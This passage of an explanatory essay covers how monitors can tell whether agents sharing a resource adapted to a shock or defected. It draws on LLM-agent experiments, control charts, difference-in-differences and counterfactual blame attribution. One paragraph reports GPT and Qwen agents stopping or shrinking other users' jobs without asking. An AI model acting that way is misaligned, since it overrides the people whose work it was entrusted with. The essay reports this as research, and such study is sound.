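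The group receives the full benefit, which is worth about 0.19 even at a discount factor of 0.90. A planner would therefore still save, and in the study's calculations the planner does preserve the reserve at 0.90. So in this model, impatience drains the reserve only when each household also ignores the harm its draws do to the others.

### Short-sighted, selfish or mistaken?

An observer can use this kind of baseline to test the excuse that a shock left no alternative. If even the planner cannot sustain the resource, the excuse holds for the group. If the planner can, the group took too much, and the second benchmark helps to show whether selfishness alone would explain it. Here it would not, which suggests a third reading besides adaptation and defection. The agents may have been short-sighted and harmed themselves along with everyone else. At a ratio of 1.2, they bought 93 to 99 per cent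 of their grid power in the second half of the run.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that the groups behaved like "impatient optimisers", since their reserve gaps match those of self-interested users with discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92. They add that this describes the reserve's decline and does not estimate any model's discount factor. Limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could have produced the same decline.

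Economists have a general reason for the same caution. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, explain that choices alone cannot reveal a discount factor, because any value fits the choices equally well under some set of payoffs. Researchers often assume a plausible figure, such as 0.95. They can narrow the possibilities by observing how people respond when their future payoffs change but their current ones don't, though several values may still remain.

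The energy study also contains evidence against a fixed preference for the present. In another test, the reserve refilled quickly but demand rose to 16.2 kWh, which kept the ratio at 1.2. The models' reserve gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72, while open access at a discount factor of 0.90 gave a gap of only 0.19. For impatience to explain the models' gaps, the same models would have to be more impatient in this test than in the others.

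Giving the models more time to reason reduced Gemini's gap at a ratio of 1.2 from 0.455 to 0.102, which suggests that its agents had mostly failed to work out the consequences. GPT's and Grok's gaps hardly changed.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that language models answering questionnaires discounted the future three to eight times less steeply than humans did, though inconsistently. But a model that seems patient on a questionnaire may still plan badly. About half the time, the small model they studied most closely chose an investment that could not pay out before its deadline.

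The instructions in the energy study may have misled the agents. They described the renewable source as giving "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when full", which is correct only while the reserve is more than half full. An agent that took this literally would expect an almost empty reserve to refill fastest, but it actually refills very slowly. Each agent saw the next inflow but had no record of earlier rounds to show that the inflow was falling. The planner benchmark shows that the households could have saved the reserve, but not that the agents had been told enough to know how.

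*Continuous versus Discrete Time in Dynamic Common Pool Resource Game Experiments* (Djiguemde, Dubois and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on people with a control that would help here. Students pumped from a simulated groundwater supply, alone or in pairs. Djiguemde and colleagues compared each student or pair with three computed types: one that considers only the current payoff, one that is self-interested but far-sighted, and one that does what is best for everyone using the water. They recalculated what each type would do from the actual water level at every step, so an early mistake did not count against a player who later managed the water well.

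| Closest type | Students alone (200) | Pairs (95) |
|---|---|---|
| Current payoff only | 5 | 17 |
| Self-interested but far-sighted | does not apply | 12 |
| Best for all users | 74 | 3 |
| None of these | 121 | 63 |

Only 37 per cent of the students managed the water optimally even when they had it to themselves, so poor foresight explains some of the waste. But students pumped for immediate gain much less often alone than in pairs. Someone who expects a partner to take the water has little reason to leave it there, and will look short-sighted to an observer. Among pairs, pumping for immediate gain was rarer when players could adjust their rate every second (3 of 49 pairs) than every ten seconds (14 of 46), perhaps because they could respond to each other sooner.

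The energy study had no such control. Its researchers could add one by giving a single agent a reserve a quarter of the size.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

A computed planner knows the rules perfectly, which no language model does. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) used a more realistic comparison in *Worse Together*. They gave several users' requests either to a single agent, called the coordinator, or to a team with one agent per user, whose agents could message each other. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code before a release, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings.

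The table gives results for two Claude models. The figures for the computing budget and the merge queue are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients seen in time without the displaced patient losing an appointment altogether.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
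| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, coordinators met a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did. Without messages, teams sharing the computing budget reached only 7 per cent of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2 per cent with Sonnet 5.

With Opus 5, the team fell 70 percentage points short of the best use of the computing budget. The coordinator, which had nobody to compete against, fell 36 points short, so about half of the team's shortfall cannot be attributed to having separate agents.

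Much of the rest came from agents doing too little. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs they never finished. An observer who saw only the poor group result might mistake the agents' inactivity for greed.

Conversely, some conduct that looked hostile went with better results. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Sacrificing a less valuable job is what a planner would do, but the user whose job disappears has a fair complaint. (Another Claude model judged whether the agents had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against people's.)

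Adding a lead agent, which directed the others and had no jobs of its own, improved the computing teams at every size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent. The agents were evidently capable of better results without any change in their goals.

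A group can also miss the best feasible result when conditions improve. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes tests in which agents chose between two servers. One had failed and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as down. In one test, nine agents had jobs left, and the recovered server could take six jobs while the other server could take two. When Claude Haiku 5.5 agents saw proof of the recovery and had been told it would last, all nine chose the recovered server, so six jobs went through instead of eight. Selfish agents would have done better, since any one of them could have guaranteed its own success by switching to the idle server.

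### What the designer has to know

All of these calculations require knowing how the resource behaves. The designer of a simulation knows this because they wrote the rules. *Kant-Q* (2026) exactly solves a simplified version of the lake from Piatti and colleagues, and finds that five far-sighted agents can each catch 120 tons over 12 months. In a real fishery, nobody knows the growth rate that precisely, and an error in it changes which cases count as "impossible" and which count as "took too much".

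A group benchmark also does not identify who took too much. In the same work, one set of learning agents, trained to maximise the total catch, kept the lake's fish from dying out and averaged 113 tons each. But they split the catch unequally, and individual agents overused the lake in 16 per cent of cases. In the energy study, the planner applies one policy to all four households, so its result does not cover a group in which only three hold back.

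The planner is also the best only among plans whose three fractions stay fixed during a run. A policy that responded to the reserve's level might do better. The depletion was still avoidable, since one workable plan is enough to show that. But if the planner had failed, that would not have proved the task impossible. "Best" also depends on what the designer counts. In fisheries models, the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the biggest catch, because fish are cheaper to catch when there are more of them, as the formulas in *Optimal fishing effort for commercial catfish (Clarias gariepinus) fishery* show.

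The most important gap for telling adaptation from defection is that the refill rate never changed during a run, though it differed between runs. The capacity of Rehm's lakes, by contrast, fell while the agents fished. The households faced scarcity from the first round, so they had no old habits to give up. An observer judging a group after a mid-run shock would have to decide when the planner is given this information, because an honest group that had no warning would look wasteful next to a planner given it in advance.

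The observer would also have to decide whether the target should move. The reserve gap already uses a moving target, half of current capacity, which falls as the reserve wears out. At a ratio of 1.2, Grok's groups lost 7.2 kWh of capacity on average, which lowered their target from 30 kWh to 26.4 kWh. The lost capacity made their later record look better, so the researchers report it separately.

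Fisheries managers face the same choice when a warming sea makes a stock less productive. *Unintended consequences of climate‐adaptive fisheries management targets* (2023) warns that recalculating the largest sustainable catch can put more pressure on a struggling stock than keeping the old target would. With logistic regrowth, for example, a fall in carrying capacity also lowers the target stock size, so boats may fish the stock below the level the old target protected. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026), however, reports that adaptive rules maintained three simulated stocks better through poor periods and allowed larger catches in good ones.

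## Replaying the same shock with a different choice

A planner benchmark can show that a group took too much. To divide the blame, a monitor has to estimate what one member's choice changed. Ye could simulate a market with and without a price cut, but a real lake can't be rerun, so a monitor has to estimate what would have happened if the member had chosen differently.

### Removing what the environment explains

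The simplest reconstruction uses an agent's own record, corrected for conditions. *A Review and Critique of Auxiliary Information-Based Process Monitoring Methods* (Saleh, Woodall and colleagues, 2021) describes a chart that Mandel proposed in 1969 for monitoring mail sorting. Busy days take more hours, so a chart of hours alone could not distinguish heavy mail from slow work. Mandel fitted a line relating hours to mail volume and charted the residual, the gap between the actual hours and the line.

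For a boat with catch $y_t$ when the stock is $x_t$, the residual is

$$e_t = y_t - (a + b\,x_t),$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from past months. Suppose the stock has varied between 70 and 100 tons, and the boat has landed about a tenth of it, with residuals that have a standard deviation of 0.4 tons. If the stock falls to 60, the line predicts 6 tons. A catch of 6.5 is well within the usual limits of three standard deviations, and a catch of 10 is ten standard deviations too high. An unadjusted chart would probably pass both, since the boat often landed 10 tons when fish were plentiful.

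Cause-selecting charts apply the same idea to a production line. *A Review and Analysis of Cause-Selecting Control Charts* (Wade and Woodall, 1993) describes them as trying to separate problems that arrive with the material from problems in the current step. Such a chart could help in judging a boat that fishes after the others, because the other boats may have caused its poor haul.

Nascimento, Batista and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0*, charted acidity and phosphate in water samples. Some samples that first raised alarms fell back inside the limits once the chart allowed for dissolved oxygen. They also compare charting two measurements jointly with charting them separately. In their calculation, the measurements normally have a correlation of 0.9, then start to move in exactly opposite directions while each keeps its usual range. A joint chart raises an alarm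 after two observations on average, while separate charts take about 370. Separate charts could similarly fail to detect a boat that began to fish hardest when fish were scarce.

*funcharts* (2022), which describes software for adjusted charts, explains that an alarm on such a chart points to a cause outside the measured conditions. The cause could be greed or a broken engine that nobody recorded. The line also shows what the boat used to catch, which may differ from what it agreed to catch. If the boat had always taken 12 per cent of the stock under an agreement that allowed 10, a catch of 7.2 tons from a stock of 60 tons would count as normal on the chart.

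After a large shock, the monitor also has to assume that the fitted line still holds below 70 tons, the lowest stock in its records. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) adds that limits set this way must allow for error in the fitted line. Nascimento and colleagues set their limits from only 30 samples, and they warn that so few can make the true false-alarm rate differ noticeably from the intended one.

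### Comparing one agent with the others

Difference-in-differences uses the other agents as the baseline. Suppose five boats each landed 10 tons before a shock. Afterwards four cut to 7 tons and the fifth cuts to 9. The fifth boat's change, minus the others' change, is

$$(9-10)-(7-10)=2.$$

Whatever affected all five boats equally cancels out, so the monitor can estimate an excess of 2 tons without measuring the shock at all.

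*Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (Mealli and Viviens, 2025) sets out the two main assumptions behind this. Parallel trends means that, without whatever set the fifth boat apart, its catch would have changed by as much as the others' did. No interference means that whatever set it apart did not affect the other boats' catches. Researchers often leave the second assumption unstated, and it is hard to defend on a shared lake.

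The table compares the estimate with the true excess in several situations. The "proper catch" is what the arrangement required of the fifth boat.

| Situation | Four boats land | Fifth boat lands | Fifth boat's proper catch | True excess | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four boats adapt correctly | 7 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Four cut further to offset the fifth | 7 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Four copy the fifth | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
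| All five are opportunistic | 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| The shock barely touched the fifth boat's waters | 7 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

In the second row, the four boats would have landed 8 tons each, but they gave up another ton to protect the lake from the fifth. Their restraint makes the fifth boat look twice as greedy as it was. Mealli and Viviens prove that with interference of unknown form, the method yields only

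$$\text{estimate} = \tau_1 - \tau_0,$$

where $\tau_1$ is the effect on the agent or group under study and $\tau_0$ is the spillover onto the comparison group. Here $\tau_1$ is 1 and $\tau_0$ is −1. When the four copy the fifth, both effects are 2 and the estimate is zero, so an estimate of zero does not clear anybody.

The last two rows involve no interference. In one, all five boats exploit the shock, so the comparison group is also in breach; in the other, the shock hit the boats unequally, so their trends were never parallel. According to *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026), parallel trends are more credible when the groups moved together beforehand and face common shocks. A monitor can check the first condition in its records, but a drought may still affect the bays differently even if the boats' trends matched while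 the lake was healthy.

A better comparison group would be boats on another lake that suffered the same drought but sold in a different market, so that they could not react to the fifth boat. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) restates the parallel trends assumption for cases with spillovers. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount, on average, if they had been neither treated nor exposed to anyone else's treatment.

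If each boat's monthly catch varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 ton, an estimate from one month before the shock and one month after has a standard deviation of about 1.6 tons, so an excess of 2 tons could also easily be due to chance.

### Holding the luck fixed

Causal replay starts from a model of how the agents and their environment produce each event. Such a model is called a structural causal model. For a multi-agent decision process, it consists of equations like

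$$S_{t+1}=f(S_t, A_t, U_{t+1}), \qquad A_{i,t}=g_i(S_t, W_{i,t}).$$

$S_t$ is the state of the environment at time $t$, $A_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s action, and $A_t$ is all agents' actions. $U$ and $W$ are random inputs, such as the weather or a skipper's whim. Given the random inputs, the equations determine everything that happens.

To replay an episode with one choice changed, a monitor takes three steps:

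1. Infer the random inputs from what actually happened.
2. Replace the chosen action, leaving the random inputs and all other equations alone.
3. Recompute everything that follows, including the other agents' responses.

Suppose the lake's capacity has fallen to 60 tons and the lake is full. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double if the month is normal but multiply by only 1.5 if it is cold. In month 1, four boats land 6 tons each and the fifth lands 10, which leaves 26 tons. Month 2 begins with 39 tons, so month 1 must have been cold. In month 2 every boat lands a tenth of the stock, and the remaining 19.5 tons grow back to 39, so month 2 was normal. The monitor now changes the fifth boat's first catch from 10 tons to 6 and keeps the weather the same.

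| | As it happened | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, month 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Fifth boat's catch | 10 | **6** |
| Fish left | 26 | 30 |
| Stock after a cold month | 39 | 45 |
| Each boat's catch, month 2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Fish left | 19.5 | 22.5 |
| Stock after a normal month | 39 | 45 |

The fifth boat's choice therefore left 6 fewer tons in the lake. If the monitor had simulated month 1 afresh instead, it might have drawn normal weather and started month 2 with 60 tons. It would then have attributed a loss of 21 tons to the boat, although the cold caused 15 of them.

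In this example we can infer the weather exactly from the log, but often we can't. Suppose disease strikes half the time, whether a boat fishes near the reef or offshore. The boat chose the reef and disease struck. Perhaps a bad month is bad in both places, so moving would not have helped. Or perhaps disease strikes exactly one of the two places each month, so moving would have saved the fish. Both models predict the same records, because the boat can fish in only one place each month.

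Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, settle such cases by assuming noise monotonicity. This means that the possible outcomes have a fixed order, such as from worse to better, and a higher random input never produces an outcome lower in that order. A bad draw at the reef is then a bad draw offshore too, so in the replay, moving does not help. They prove that some model satisfying this assumption fits any multi-agent decision process of the type they study. No record of what happened could therefore contradict the assumption, and a monitor would need other grounds to believe it.

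### How much of the effect runs through other agents

In the replay of the lake, the stock ends 6 tons higher, but that figure combines two opposite effects. More fish survive month 1, and the boats respond by catching more in month 2. If month 2 still began with 39 tons but each boat landed the 4.5 tons it would have landed from a stock of 45, 16.5 tons would remain and double to 33. The boats' response alone would therefore have lowered the final stock by 6 tons, and the extra fish raised it by 12.

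Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that this kind of split always adds up:

$$\underbrace{45-39}_{\text{total effect}} \;=\; \underbrace{(33-39)}_{\text{through the agents}} \;-\; \underbrace{(33-45)}_{\text{lost without the environment}}$$

The last term compares the replay with a world in which the agents respond to the changed choice but the environment does not. A more obvious way to measure the environment's part is to hold everyone's later actions fixed and let only the fish respond, but that result and the agents' part do not, in general, add up to the total.

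The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. At each step, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician can accept it or choose another. In one run the treatment failed. Replaying that run gave an estimated 82 per cent chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and chosen drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation. About 46 per cent of this effect came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54 per cent from the change in the patient's condition.

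*Agent-Specific Effects* measures how much of an action's effect passes through chosen agents. For example, a different AI recommendation might lead to a better outcome only because the clinician would have overridden it. To test this, the method first replays the run with the alternative recommendation and records the clinician's actions. It then replays the run with the AI's actual recommendations but has the clinician act as in the first replay. Any improvement over the real outcome must have come through the clinician.

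Triantafyllou and colleagues applied this to failed treatments and found 9,197 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly strongly, close to 40 per cent of the AI's alternatives on this list would have raised it by more than 75 points through the clinician's decisions. Someone who judged the AI only by the total effect would often have blamed it for not prompting the clinician to decide better. The effect through the clinician shrank as trust grew and vanished when the clinician accepted everything. Even then, an older method that follows paths through the causal model gave a positive effect.

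When several agents respond, their separate effects may not add up to their joint effect either. Suppose the fish die out only if two boats both raise their catches. Neither increase has any effect alone, so the separate effects add up to zero even though the two increases together wipe out the fish. To calculate each agent's Shapley value, we add the agents one at a time in every possible order and average the difference that the agent makes when it joins. Here each boat makes the whole difference when it joins second and none when it joins first, so each is assigned half of the effect.

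Across 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments, the sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their combined effect by up to 95 per cent, while their Shapley shares always added up to it. But the Shapley method can miss the influence of an agent that acts only through others. In a simulated delivery task, a language model instructed two other programs, which did the carrying. When Triantafyllou and colleagues forced one carrier to pick up a different object, the language model changed the delivery instructions, but its share was still zero because it could not move anything itself. A skipper who radios orders to other boats might also be assigned no share of the effect.

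These experiments provide evidence about tracing effects, but none of them tests whether defection can be detected. The clinician and the AI shared the goal of keeping the patient alive, and neither could gain at the other's expense.

### From effect to responsibility

Courts often use the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) examines where this test and a refinement by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl misidentify causes when agents react to one another.

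In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine. The refinement lets a judge hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed. The bodyguard's choice of water then counts as a cause of the death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Making the same mistake on the lake would mean blaming a skipper who spared the fish in one bay for what a poacher then took from it. Under the 2022 definition, the bodyguard is not a cause, because changing the assassin's choice alone would have saved the victim.

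In a second example, an assassin poisons the water at the first opportunity but would otherwise have done so at the second. An earlier measure of responsibility gives this assassin only one half, because two actions would have to change for the victim to survive. Under that measure, a boat that overfished in June would be less responsible if it would otherwise have overfished in July. The measures proposed in 2022 assign full responsibility in such cases.

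Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a card game in which two agents bid as a team. Correcting the older definitions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50 to 112 per cent depending on the measure. In one five-round draw, they found 19 combinations of causes and circumstances under which the team would have won. Which agent bore more responsibility depended on how the measure counted these combinations.

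Responsibility should also depend on what an agent was able to do. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If the first car brakes, it has a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop. If the second brakes, its chance of failing is 60 per cent. Neither brakes, and they crash. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib calculate the chance of a crash if that group acts as it did and any other cars do their best to prevent one.

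| Cars that act as they did | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 |
| Only the first | 0.60 |
| Only the second | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The Shapley value then averages what each car adds. For the first car, this is

$$\tfrac12(0.60-0.12)+\tfrac12(1.00-0.20)=0.64,$$

and for the second it is 0.24. The first car bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88, since the cars could not have removed the last 0.12 whatever they did. If the second car had no working brakes at all, the same calculation would give it a share of zero and the first car 0.80.

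This is close to what a monitor needs for a boat that cannot avoid overfishing. But deciding what a crew is "able" to do can involve a moral judgement. A crew without savings is physically able to stay in port and starve, so the formula would assign it a share of the blame unless the designer removed that option. Mu and Najib do not present their measure as an account of moral responsibility.

### The alternative carries the norm

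Every boat that lands a fish leaves fewer for the others, so causing a loss is not enough to count as defection. The size of the loss also depends on which alternative choice the monitor replays. The figures below are for the cold first month in the example above.

| Boat and actual catch | Catch in the replay | Loss attributed to the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth boat, 10 tons | 0 | 15 tons |
| Fifth boat, 10 tons | 6 | 6 tons |
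| Fifth boat, 10 tons | 12 | −3 tons |
| Any other boat, 6 tons | 0 | 9 tons |

If the monitor compares every boat with one that stays in port, a boat that kept exactly to its share left the lake with 9 fewer tons of fish. That is more than the loss attributed to the fifth boat when the monitor compares it with a boat that took its share. If the monitor compares the fifth boat with a greedier one, the fifth boat appears to have saved fish. All four figures are correct, but they answer different questions, and the causal model can't be used to decide which question matters. The monitor has to take the alternative from the arrangement, preferably before it knows whose catch it will judge.

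A breach can also be harmless, and serious harm can occur without a breach, as it did under the whaling quotas. The replayed loss does not show how much harm the agent should have expected when it chose. The fifth boat's extra 4 tons led to a loss of 6 tons for the lake because the month was cold. In a normal month, the loss would have been 8 tons. If both kinds of weather were equally likely, the skipper should have expected a loss of 7 tons. Methods for assigning blame therefore also consider what an agent could have foreseen. In the sepsis example, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that if the clinician could not have predicted how the AI would respond, the clinician would bear 73.5 per cent of the blame, which excludes the part of the effect that came through the AI's later recommendations.

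### What a real monitor would have to know

To replay a month on the lake, a monitor needs a record of the stock, the capacity and every catch. It also needs a model of fish growth that stays accurate after the shock. If the model still used the old capacity, the monitor would mistake the fall for a run of bad luck and carry that error into every replay.

The other agents are harder to model. The monitor has to know what each boat would have landed if the stock had been 45 tons instead of 39. In a test with six simulated agents moving through a network, Triantafyllou and colleagues found that the estimated effects stayed fairly accurate when they misjudged each agent's rate of random moves by up to 5 percentage points. Assuming the wrong order of outcomes could cause much larger errors. In the sepsis simulation, where they did not know the true causal model, their main patterns held under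 five other randomly chosen orders.

Their method also assumes that each agent's policy stays the same throughout the episode, which isn't true of an agent that learns during it. An operator with saved copies of its AI agents could restore the version that was running at the time and observe how it responds to a stock of 45. An outside authority would rarely have access to those copies.

The random inputs must also be independent of one another. Suppose two skippers agreed by radio to overfish. If the monitor had no record of the call, it would treat their catches as independent choices. In the replay, it would change one skipper's catch and leave the other's the same, even though the second skipper might have backed out if the first had.

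Private excuses cause a similar problem. In the equations, anything that affects a boat's catch but is missing from the recorded state, such as a broken engine, a debt or greed, becomes part of that boat's random input $W$. The replay can estimate how much the catch harmed the lake under any of these explanations, but it holds the reason fixed without identifying it. To find out more, the monitor would still need an inspection or a price for exceeding the limit.

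Computation limits the method to fairly small groups. An exact Shapley division requires evaluating every subset of agents, which means 32 subsets for five boats and more than a million for twenty. The 2022 work on causes searched through all the agents' alternative actions and assumed that the random inputs and policies were fully known.

When the records fit several models, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest calculating a range instead of a single figure. If the monitor could not tell whether month 1 was cold or normal, it could still calculate that the fifth boat's extra catch had reduced the lake's fish stock by 6 to 8 tons. A charge of 6 tons would not exceed the damage in either case.
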